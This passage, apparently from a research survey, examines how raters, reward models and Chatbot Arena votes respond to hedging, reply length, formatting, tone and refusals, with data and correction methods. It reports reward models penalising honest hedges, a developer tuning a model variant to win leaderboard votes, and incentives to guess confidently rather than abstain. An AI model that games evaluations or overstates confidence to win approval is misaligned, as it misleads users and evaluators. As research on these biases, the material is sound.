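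| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the authoritative replies wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in the cautious replies three times as often as in the authoritative ones. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked 300 replies, or about 60 for each of five instructions (two of which varied the complexity of the language), and they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. Still, a gap as wide as 2.2% versus 24.6% is unlikely to be chance.

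Tone swayed these raters even though their instructions told them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned only 60 pence for each pair of replies, and many evidently did not check thoroughly. They also agreed with each other least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are easy to spot. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a smaller pool of trained raters with better incentives.

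The experiment is stronger evidence about belief than about preference. A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, scoring the cautious replies lowest and the authoritative ones slightly above the default. Across all replies, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made replies shorter. In an earlier round of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any of the other nine types of error, and much more than factual mistakes did. The low scores for cautious replies may therefore reflect missing content as much as tone. The link between tone and score also varied by chatbot. Cohere's larger model sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of quality, so a chatbot can earn good ratings without sounding sure of everything.

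### The same answer with and without a hedge

A study could separate the effect of tone from that of content by asking people to choose between two versions of the same answer, one hedged and one not. Neither Zhou's team nor Hosking's ran this test with human raters, but several groups have run it with reward models, which are much cheaper to query.

Zhou and colleagues gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions such as "What is the capital of X?", each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain openings would mean that the plain one wins more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the 9% difference in the training data. However, none of these replies contained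 an answer, so the results may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete replies.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of complete replies from RewardBench, a test set in which one reply in each pair is known to be better. They made two copies of each reply, adding a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other, with an instruction explaining the scale. The two reward models they examined most closely consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better reply carried the low confidence score and the worse reply the high one, the models picked the worse reply much more often than before.

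This design holds the answer fixed, but few chatbots end their replies with a number out of ten. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedges in ordinary words, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Four of their five reward models were near the top of a 2026 leaderboard. The fifth, DeBERTa, is the OpenAssistant model that Zhou's team had tested.

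Penalizing hedged answers is not always a fault in a reward model. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to judge the question should rank answers in this order, from highest to lowest: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. The first column of the table shows how much less often, on average over four datasets, the right answer beat a wrong one when a hedge was added to the right answer. The other two columns cover MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects.

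| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong one (%) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 46.0 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 30.9 | 2.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 56.8 | 28.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46.3 | 2.4 |

The hedge lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. For three of the five models, a right answer with a hedge scored lower than a wrong answer without one more than half the time. The results in the last column are worse, because developers should want to reward a hedge on a wrong answer, and the three Skywork models almost never did. The newer models lost more accuracy than the old one, DeBERTa, but DeBERTa had less to lose. In a related test on school mathematics, it picked the right solution over a wrong one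 only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

AllenAI's model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a dataset with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one 62.6% of the time. On questions where it ranked the unhedged answers wrongly, it also scored the right answer higher with a hedge than without one about three times in four. So a reward model can favour hedges on questions that are hard for it, although the effect was much weaker for the same model on the other three datasets.

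These tests show that current reward models penalise hedges even when the answer stays the same, but not that the models learned this from people who dislike hedges. Raters may have voted against hedged replies because the replies were wrong or incomplete, and the reward model may then have learned to treat the hedge itself as a bad sign. Three of the five models also share a training method, so they are not five independent cases.

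Two papers suggest that the penalty on hedging comes from preference training rather than from the pretrained language models that developers usually turn into reward models. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty tended to appear in questions. When such phrases were added to prompts, expressions of certainty led to 7% lower accuracy than expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models used more weakeners than strengtheners before preference training, and more strengtheners than weakeners after it. Neither paper can show whether raters voted against hedging itself or against bad replies that happened to contain hedges.

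In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) states as fact that raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty. The paper builds a philosophical account of chatbot dishonesty on this claim but offers no new measurements.

### Repairing the reward

If the penalty comes from the reward model, developers could correct it there without changing how people vote. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, both of which modify PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training a chatbot against a reward model.

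The first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model using a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of both replies in each training pair. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if the reply was the chosen one, and the low-confidence copy higher if it was the rejected one.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic. The chatbot gives an answer with a confidence s between 0 and 1. The program removes the confidence statement, obtains the reward r̂ for the answer alone, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, Δ. The final reward is

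r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Subtracting Δ from both sides gives a simpler form:

r − Δ = 2s(r̂ − Δ).

Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward for a better-than-average answer and lowers it for a worse one. At s = 1 the chatbot's gain or loss relative to the average doubles, at s = 0.5 it stays the same, and at s = 0 it disappears. Because r changes linearly with s, a chatbot that expects to beat the average does best by stating full confidence, and otherwise by stating none. The formula discourages confident bad answers, but it doesn't reward a chatbot for saying 70% when that is its honest estimate.

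Leng and colleagues measured the result with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a version of Llama3-8B trained with ordinary PPO had an error of 17.3%. PPO-M reduced this to 12.1% and PPO-C to 4.6%, while accuracy stayed at 76–77%. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. Both methods made the model overstate its confidence less, but neither made it better at telling which of its answers were wrong. AUROC, which measures that ability, was 0.58 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C.

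The same results only partly support the claim that preference training makes calibration worse. When the models answered without reasoning first, ordinary PPO raised Mistral-7B's calibration error on five of six tests, mostly slightly, but lowered Llama3-8B's on four of six. Both repairs also treat an answer as good if raters or the reward model liked it. If raters liked a confident falsehood, PPO-M would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in it. Rewards computed from correctness avoid that problem but need questions with known answers.

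Fein and colleagues repaired their reward models without any retraining. Before a reward model computes a score, it turns the prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, h. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, p, that tracks hedging. Removing the part of h that lies along p leaves

h − (p · h)p,

from which the model computes its score as usual. This brought the penalty for hedging down from an average of 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 for each model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

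After the repair, the reward models still preferred the right answer stated directly if they had ranked it first when no answers were hedged. If they had ranked it lower, they mostly preferred it with a hedge. This is close to the desired behavior, because the penalty for hedging now depends on how accurate the reward model is on the subject. A similar repair for labels of low, medium and high confidence was less reliable. It raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently by removing useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the repaired reward models, so they could not tell whether it would hedge more, or in the right places.

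Developers can also change what raters judge. The honesty rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a confident, entirely wrong reply 1 out of 5 and "I don't know" a 3. The honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) credits replies that state precisely what is uncertain. Such rubrics depend on raters knowing which replies are wrong, and Hosking's crowdworkers often didn't know.

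### Believing and relying on hedged answers

Hedges affect whether people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent. Participants saw only the beginning of each reply and had to decide whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is," as often as on confident ones, so leaving out a hedge has much the same effect on readers as claiming certainty.

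New groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Relying on Marvin earned 1 point if he was right and lost 1 if he was wrong, while looking up the answer earned 0. This is the scoring rule with L = 1, applied to the reader instead of the model. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on him would finish with 0 points.

When Marvin hedged only his wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In a second version, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. They made the right decision in 76% of these early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's hedges had become reliable by then. In a third version, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. Players did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%, so false confidence did more lasting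 damage than needless hedging. Zhou's team excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to guard against careless ones, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well players did.

People may read a chatbot's hedges differently in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language. Each participant answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again seeing only the start of each reply. Because the same people answered in both languages, a difference between the two can't be explained by one group being more trusting than another.

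The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it expressed strong confidence on exam questions in each language. They multiplied this error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often a reader would rely on a confident wrong answer.

| Language | Reliance on confident openings (%) | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong (%) | Estimated risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
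| French | 54.5 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| German | 61.9 | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Japanese | 78.9 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The estimated risk in Japanese is about 1.6 times that in English. This estimate combines reliance on unfinished replies about geography with errors on a different set of questions, so it is more useful for comparing languages than for forecasting. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, but participants were also more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges mean less in a language whose speakers use them often. If so, training a chatbot to hedge more could gradually make each hedge less informative.

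Whether people rely on an answer depends on the stakes as well as on their belief in it, since a person may check an answer they think is probably right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures belief more directly by having participants read hedges that models produced in seven languages and give a range for the confidence each one conveys.

### When hedges help

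Some experiments have found that people respond well to hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites Kim et al. (2024) and Xu et al. (2025) as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. Rathi et al. describe Xu et al.'s finding more narrowly, as an increase in trust when a chatbot expressed medium uncertainty. Satisfaction is close to what a preference vote records, so these results count against any general claim that people dislike hedged answers.

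These findings are also compatible with the small penalty in the preference data. The benefits come from reliable hedges, which appear when the answer is doubtful and not otherwise, and a reader needs some experience with a chatbot to know whether its hedges are reliable. Marvin's players found out after every round whether he had been right. Even when his hedges were accurate from the start, the players took about 20 rounds to use them almost perfectly. A rater who compares two replies from unnamed chatbots, and never learns which was right, can't tell a chatbot that hedges only doubtful answers from one that hedges everything.

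## Length and style in Chatbot Arena votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena are in the same position as that rater, but they can see at a glance how long a reply is and whether it has headings and bullet points. The site's operators have estimated how strongly these features predict votes and found that voters respond to more than correctness.

### Who votes and who watches the ranking

The site began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. Visitors can also chat with a model of their choice, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the chatbots' names appear count towards the public ranking. In a 2024 Latent Space podcast, *In the Arena*, project leaders Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang said that many people came for the free access and that those who voted tended to be early adopters. Angelopoulos said the site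 claimed to represent only "the people that come and vote", not the world.

Arena removes some votes before computing ratings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on repeats of the most common prompts, which discards about 10% of votes. It also describes filters to catch visitors who try to make a chatbot reveal its name or whose voting patterns are statistically odd. None of these filters checks whether the winning reply was true.

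Laboratories care about the ranking partly because investors do. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. By June 2026, Arena, the company behind the ranking, had annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Laboratories can also enter unreleased models on the site under codenames. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the company gives them the results and shares conversation data to help them improve the models.

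The top models' scores are close together. In the first week of September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site IT之家, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points and the rest of the top ten at 1,492 or above. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning about 64% of votes, so the first model would beat the tenth only about 52% of the time. A mild preference shared by many voters can therefore decide which model comes first.

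### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS, the Berkeley group that then ran Chatbot Arena, asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with their reputations. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates each model's rating with length and formatting held equal.

For every vote, the method counts four things in each reply: tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes), headers, pieces of bold text and list items. The last three are Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. For each feature f, it takes the difference between replies A and B as a share of their total:

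(f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>) / (f<sub>A</sub> + f<sub>B</sub>).

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The method then normalises these values to put the four features on a comparable scale, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula, which otherwise contains only the two ratings:

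P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ξ<sub>A</sub> − ξ<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>3</sub>z<sub>3</sub> + γ<sub>4</sub>z<sub>4</sub>)</sup>).

Each z is a normalised difference, and each γ is a coefficient shared by all models. A logistic regression estimates the ratings and coefficients together. The style-controlled leaderboard uses the ratings alone, so it shows how often A should beat B when their replies match on all four features.

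LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting only and with length only.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so lists seem appealing mostly because replies with lists tend to be longer.

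To see what 0.249 means for a vote, suppose chatbot A writes 600 tokens and chatbot B writes 200, with the same formatting. The proportional difference is 400/800, or 0.5. LMSYS does not state how large a difference makes one normalised unit, so assume that 0.5 does. If the two chatbots have equal ratings, A's predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.249</sup>) = 56.2%,

instead of 50%. That is as much as A would gain from a 43-point lead on the leaderboard.

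Now suppose B is the better chatbot, with a rating 0.2 higher, so that it would win 55% of votes if the replies were equally long. A's extra length gives it an advantage of 0.249, so A leads by 0.249 − 0.2 = 0.049 and wins 51.2% of votes. If A always writes three times as much as B, the ordinary leaderboard ranks A first. The style-controlled leaderboard adjusts for length and ranks B first, about 35 points ahead.

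The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably. The table shows ranks before and after the adjustment, for all prompts and for a harder subset. Models with overlapping margins of error can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts: before | After | Hard prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
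| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

How far a model moves in the rankings depends on its own style as well as on the coefficients. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, presumably because Opus used less formatting than its rivals.

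Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for sixth place, even though GPT-4o mini gave two and a half times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA. Arena prompts cover far more than obscure facts, and GPT-4o mini may have earned its votes on other kinds of questions. Still, readers could tell little from a model's rank about how often it made things up.

### From an option to the default

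LMSYS first offered style control as a separate view. Angelopoulos said on the podcast that making it the default would mean "introducing your opinion" about what should count. One of the hosts replied that having no opinion is also an opinion. Style control has been the default view since May 2025, with the same four features, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a paper that applies the same method to its own votes.

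The default doesn't cover every leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, and it returned the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings while it studied the difference. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, as it had for length.

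The site's researchers, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also tested tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They used a Gemini model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and counted emojis. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The sorting instructions describe a neutral tone as calm, factual and objective, so voters preferred enthusiasm to the tone one might expect of a careful expert.

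That 64% is a raw win rate, and enthusiastic replies may also have been longer or better. In a regression that included length and formatting, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was near zero, at −0.004.

### The same effect elsewhere

AlpacaEval, an automatic test, uses GPT-4 as the judge in place of human voters. GPT-4 compares a chatbot's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that they could change a model's score just by asking it to write more or less. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard replies when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

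They corrected for this with a regression much like Arena's, except that the length term is

tanh((length<sub>A</sub> − length<sub>B</sub>) / σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a reply is much longer than its rival, further length hardly changes the prediction. Setting the term to zero gives the win rate expected for replies of equal length. After this correction, the concise and verbose versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

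The most likely explanation for that improvement is that the judge favoured length much more than Arena's voters did. The Arena ranking used for comparison had no style control yet, so it still included voters' preference for long replies. If the judge had valued length exactly as they did, removing the effect of length from its scores should have made the two rankings less alike.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, found a large length effect among users of its own chat application. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer two replies, one of them from the model already in use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that, in raw win rates, a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and a reply 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also call both replies good or both bad. Most of these users were casual voters,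 about 60% of whom took part in three or fewer comparisons, so the preference for length isn't limited to Arena's enthusiasts.

Scale's regression can control for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Controlling for all three moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone, but stayed ninth with all three controls.

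Such coefficients need careful interpretation. Slower replies, for example, won more votes even after Scale allowed for length and formatting. Scale suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, but warns that the regression may have missed some other difference between fast and slow replies. It could also have missed some other difference between long and short ones.

Human preference votes don't favour the longer reply in every setting. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators judged role-playing replies against detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer reply won only 51% of comparisons. The replies were short, and winners and losers differed by a median of just three tokens, so annotators had little difference in length to reward.

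### Tuning models for votes

If voters like a certain style, developers can gain votes by training for it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models. They also found that a reward model developed a significant bias towards a format even when less than 1% of its training data was biased that way.

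The format bias then spread to chatbots through two common uses of reward models. One is to generate several replies and keep the one that scores highest. The other is to train the chatbot in repeated rounds on the replies the reward model prefers. Both methods exploited the bias, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. The emoji result differs from that of Chen, Chiang and colleagues, whose regression found almost no effect of emojis on Arena votes. A bias that a reward model learns from its training data may not match what Arena's visitors like.

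When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that people could not download. The site said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

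Style control accounted for only a small part of the difference. With length and formatting held equal, the experimental version still ranked fifth. It dropped further when Chen, Chiang and colleagues also adjusted for tone and emojis. The two versions could also have differed in ability, so the gap between 2nd and 32nd can't be attributed to style alone. But a developer that trains for votes can improve any quality voters like, including those the regression doesn't adjust for. Arena now requires developers who announce a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

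*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, appeared later that month and argued that the problem went beyond one model. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best variant's score. It also argued that large companies received far more of the site's data, which let them fit their models to Arena "rather than general model quality" (quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). When Singh's team trained a model on increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

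Arena disputed both arguments. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would inflate a score by only about 11 points, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It attributed the paper's much larger gains, of 100 points or more, to a simulation with arbitrary settings. On the 112%, it replied that Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts, so it involves no human votes.

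The concern remains even though the objection about Arena-Hard is correct. Chiang explained on the podcast that his team built the test from Arena prompts to give developers a quick substitute for votes, so training on Arena data could also help a model win real votes. The size of that effect is unknown, particularly because model judges seem to favour length more than people do.

Arena's 11 points also measure only luck, the amount by which the best of many variants looks better than it is. If a variant really does win more votes because it writes longer or more cheerful replies, it will keep that advantage as new votes come in. Arena maintains in its reply that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but a more popular style counts as an improvement on a leaderboard of votes.

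Arena's FAQ describes this kind of selection as a benefit, saying that visitors' feedback can influence "which models move forward". Kalai and colleagues argued that accuracy scores shape models, but they had no records of how laboratories choose between versions. For preference votes, there is at least evidence that companies test many versions on Arena before release, and that one company built a version to win votes there.

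### Is a preference for length a bias?

Readers often have good reason to prefer a longer reply, so the effect of length on votes isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who asks how to fix a bicycle brake may need six steps, and a numbered list makes them easier to follow. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer, but it lets the reader check the reasoning. LMSYS cites worked solutions as an example of something that could make replies both longer and better, and acknowledges that its regression doesn't account for this.

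Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this argument more formally in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-based Preference Evaluations*. They attribute a reply's wins to its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, which tends to grow with length. On this account, a judge may pick the longer of two equally desirable replies just because it contains more information.

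If they are right, style control can overcorrect. Suppose chatbot A explains its answers and chatbot B does not, and voters value the explanations. Because longer replies win more often, the regression attributes part of A's success to length, and A loses credit for something useful. If voters instead reward padding, the same adjustment is fair. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because both produce a positive coefficient for length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French government-backed arena, raises the same objection to LMSYS's study. It found that the effects of formatting, length and language overlap, and that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning.

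People's votes follow style, and Angelopoulos said it was "not clear whether that's good or bad." He presented style control as a tool for those who want to compare models at equal length. LMSYS's post proposed randomised trials as the next step. In such a trial, voters would see the same answer with or without padding, or with or without an explanation, and the difference in votes would show which kind of length they reward.

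### What style effects imply about hedging

People who doubt that voters reward honesty sometimes cite these results, which partly support their case. The rankings change after adjusting for length and bold text, so they don't reflect correctness alone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that voters choose an enthusiastic reply over a calm, factual one more often than not. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that preference-based evaluation only weakly constrains factual correctness and honesty.

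These results don't show that voters penalise hedged answers, because neither Arena's regression nor Scale's includes a term for certainty. Length and tone are not reliable measures of it, since a long reply can be full of warnings and a cheerful one can express doubt.

Hedging also lengthens a reply, which should help it very slightly if voters like length. Adding a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a 200-token answer creates a proportional difference of 10/410, or 0.024. On the scale assumed in the earlier example, that raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 50.3%. If voters penalize hedges as heavily as some reward models do, the extra length won't make up for the penalty.

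A preference for length could also encourage falsehoods by penalizing chatbots that leave out doubtful details. If three of ten details are doubtful, a chatbot can omit them without hedging or saying "I don't know", which makes its reply more reliable but shorter. Voters who choose a rival's longer reply with all ten details then reward the chatbot that included the doubtful ones. This would happen even if voters had nothing against hedges, though none of these studies measured how often it does.

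Researchers could test for a hedging penalty directly by counting hedges as a fifth feature. They could start with Zhou and colleagues' list of 105 hedges and use LMArena's *arena rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, which accepts extra features and works with vote sets the site has released. The coefficient would show whether hedged replies lose more often than their length and formatting predict. But as with Zhou's own counts, showing that the hedges caused the losses would also require a measure of whether each answer was right.

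Length matters much more for outright abstentions than for hedges. "I don't know" is about four tokens long, so against a 200-token reply the proportional difference is −196/204, or −0.96, close to the minimum of −1. On the same assumed scale, the regression predicts that it would win 38% of votes against a chatbot with an equal rating, purely because it is short. Style control would then attribute much of the loss to length, even if voters disliked getting no answer. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as another possible feature for the regression, but its published results include no coefficient for them.

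## How refusals and "I don't know" fare with Arena voters and model judges

Replies that decline a request do much worse in Arena votes than their length would predict. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how they fared in 49,938 Arena battles, each with a single prompt, two replies and a vote.

### Refusals in Arena votes

Pasch sorted 3,500 replies by hand into five types and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

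In an ethical refusal, the chatbot declines a request as harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or the ability, as when someone asks for the current gold price and it replies that it has no access to real-time data. In a disclaimer, it raises either kind of concern but still tries to answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

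| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |

Refusals often tie, probably because both chatbots tend to decline the same requests. The short length of refusals explains little of the penalty. In a regression that controlled for length, the chatbots competing and the type of opposing reply, a technical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37.

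Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly objectionable. Pasch ran the prompts that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them. Ethical refusals won 11% of battles on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, many of which asked for things like edgy jokes or ways to cheat in video games. The win rate was 17% for hate speech and 15% for requests about illegal activity, but only 5% for sexual or violent content.

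Ethical and technical refusals both did better when they engaged with the subject of the prompt. Longer ethical refusals also won more often, perhaps because they gave reasons or offered alternatives, but length made no clear difference to technical refusals.

Of the five types, technical refusals are the closest to abstention. Pasch's definition includes a lack of information, so it would cover "I don't know when that mathematician was born", but it would also cover "I can't open web pages", which doesn't express doubt about a fact. The 16% is therefore an average over several kinds of reply, and plain admissions of ignorance could do better or worse. Pasch also had no equivalent of the moderation tool to separate technical refusals on questions nobody could answer from those on questions the other chatbot answered correctly. The difference matters because voters have good reason to prefer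 a correct answer to a refusal.

Technical disclaimers are the type closest to hedging. In one example, the chatbot says it can't predict a football team's lineup for sure, then suggests a likely one. In the regression, technical disclaimers lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points. But the category also includes remarks such as "I'm not a medical professional", which some voters may dislike as boilerplate even if they welcome honest doubt.

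### What abstaining costs in rating points

On the Elo scale that Chiang and colleagues first used, a chatbot that wins a share w of its battles against an opponent is ahead of it by

400 log<sub>10</sub>(w / (1 − w))

points. Suppose a chatbot wins half its battles when both models answer. It abstains on one prompt in ten and wins 20% of those battles. Its overall share is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47,

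and the formula gives 400 log<sub>10</sub>(0.47/0.53), a loss of about 21 points.

When Pasch's win rates replace the assumed 20%, the result depends on how one counts ties. The first two rows of measured results treat a tie as half a win. The last row uses only battles against ordinary answers, for which Pasch gives a 13% win rate, and counts everything else as a loss, so its result is an upper limit.

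| Replies on one prompt in ten | Score in those battles | Overall score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 20% | 47.0% | 21 |
| Technical refusals, ties count half | 35.5% | 48.6% | 10 |
| Ethical refusals, ties count half | 28.5% | 47.9% | 15 |
| Technical refusals against ordinary answers, ties count as losses | 13% | 46.3% | 26 |

A loss of ten points is large at the top of the leaderboard, where 15 points separated the first and tenth models in September 2026. But refusing one prompt in ten is a high rate for Arena. At the 3.2% rate of technical refusals in Pasch's data, a model would lose about 3 points, with ties counted as half.

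Even these figures may overstate the incentive to guess, because they compare abstaining with an answer that wins half the time. A chatbot that doesn't know the answer can only abstain or guess, and its guesses will often be wrong. If voters spotted enough of the wrong guesses to bring the score for guessing down to 35.5%, abstaining would score just as well. Pasch did not check whether the replies that beat refusals were true, so the votes don't show how far voters are from that point.

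If a ranking left out battles with refusals, the chatbot in the example would return to 50%. But any chatbot could then protect its rating by refusing prompts on which it would probably lose.

### Language models as judges

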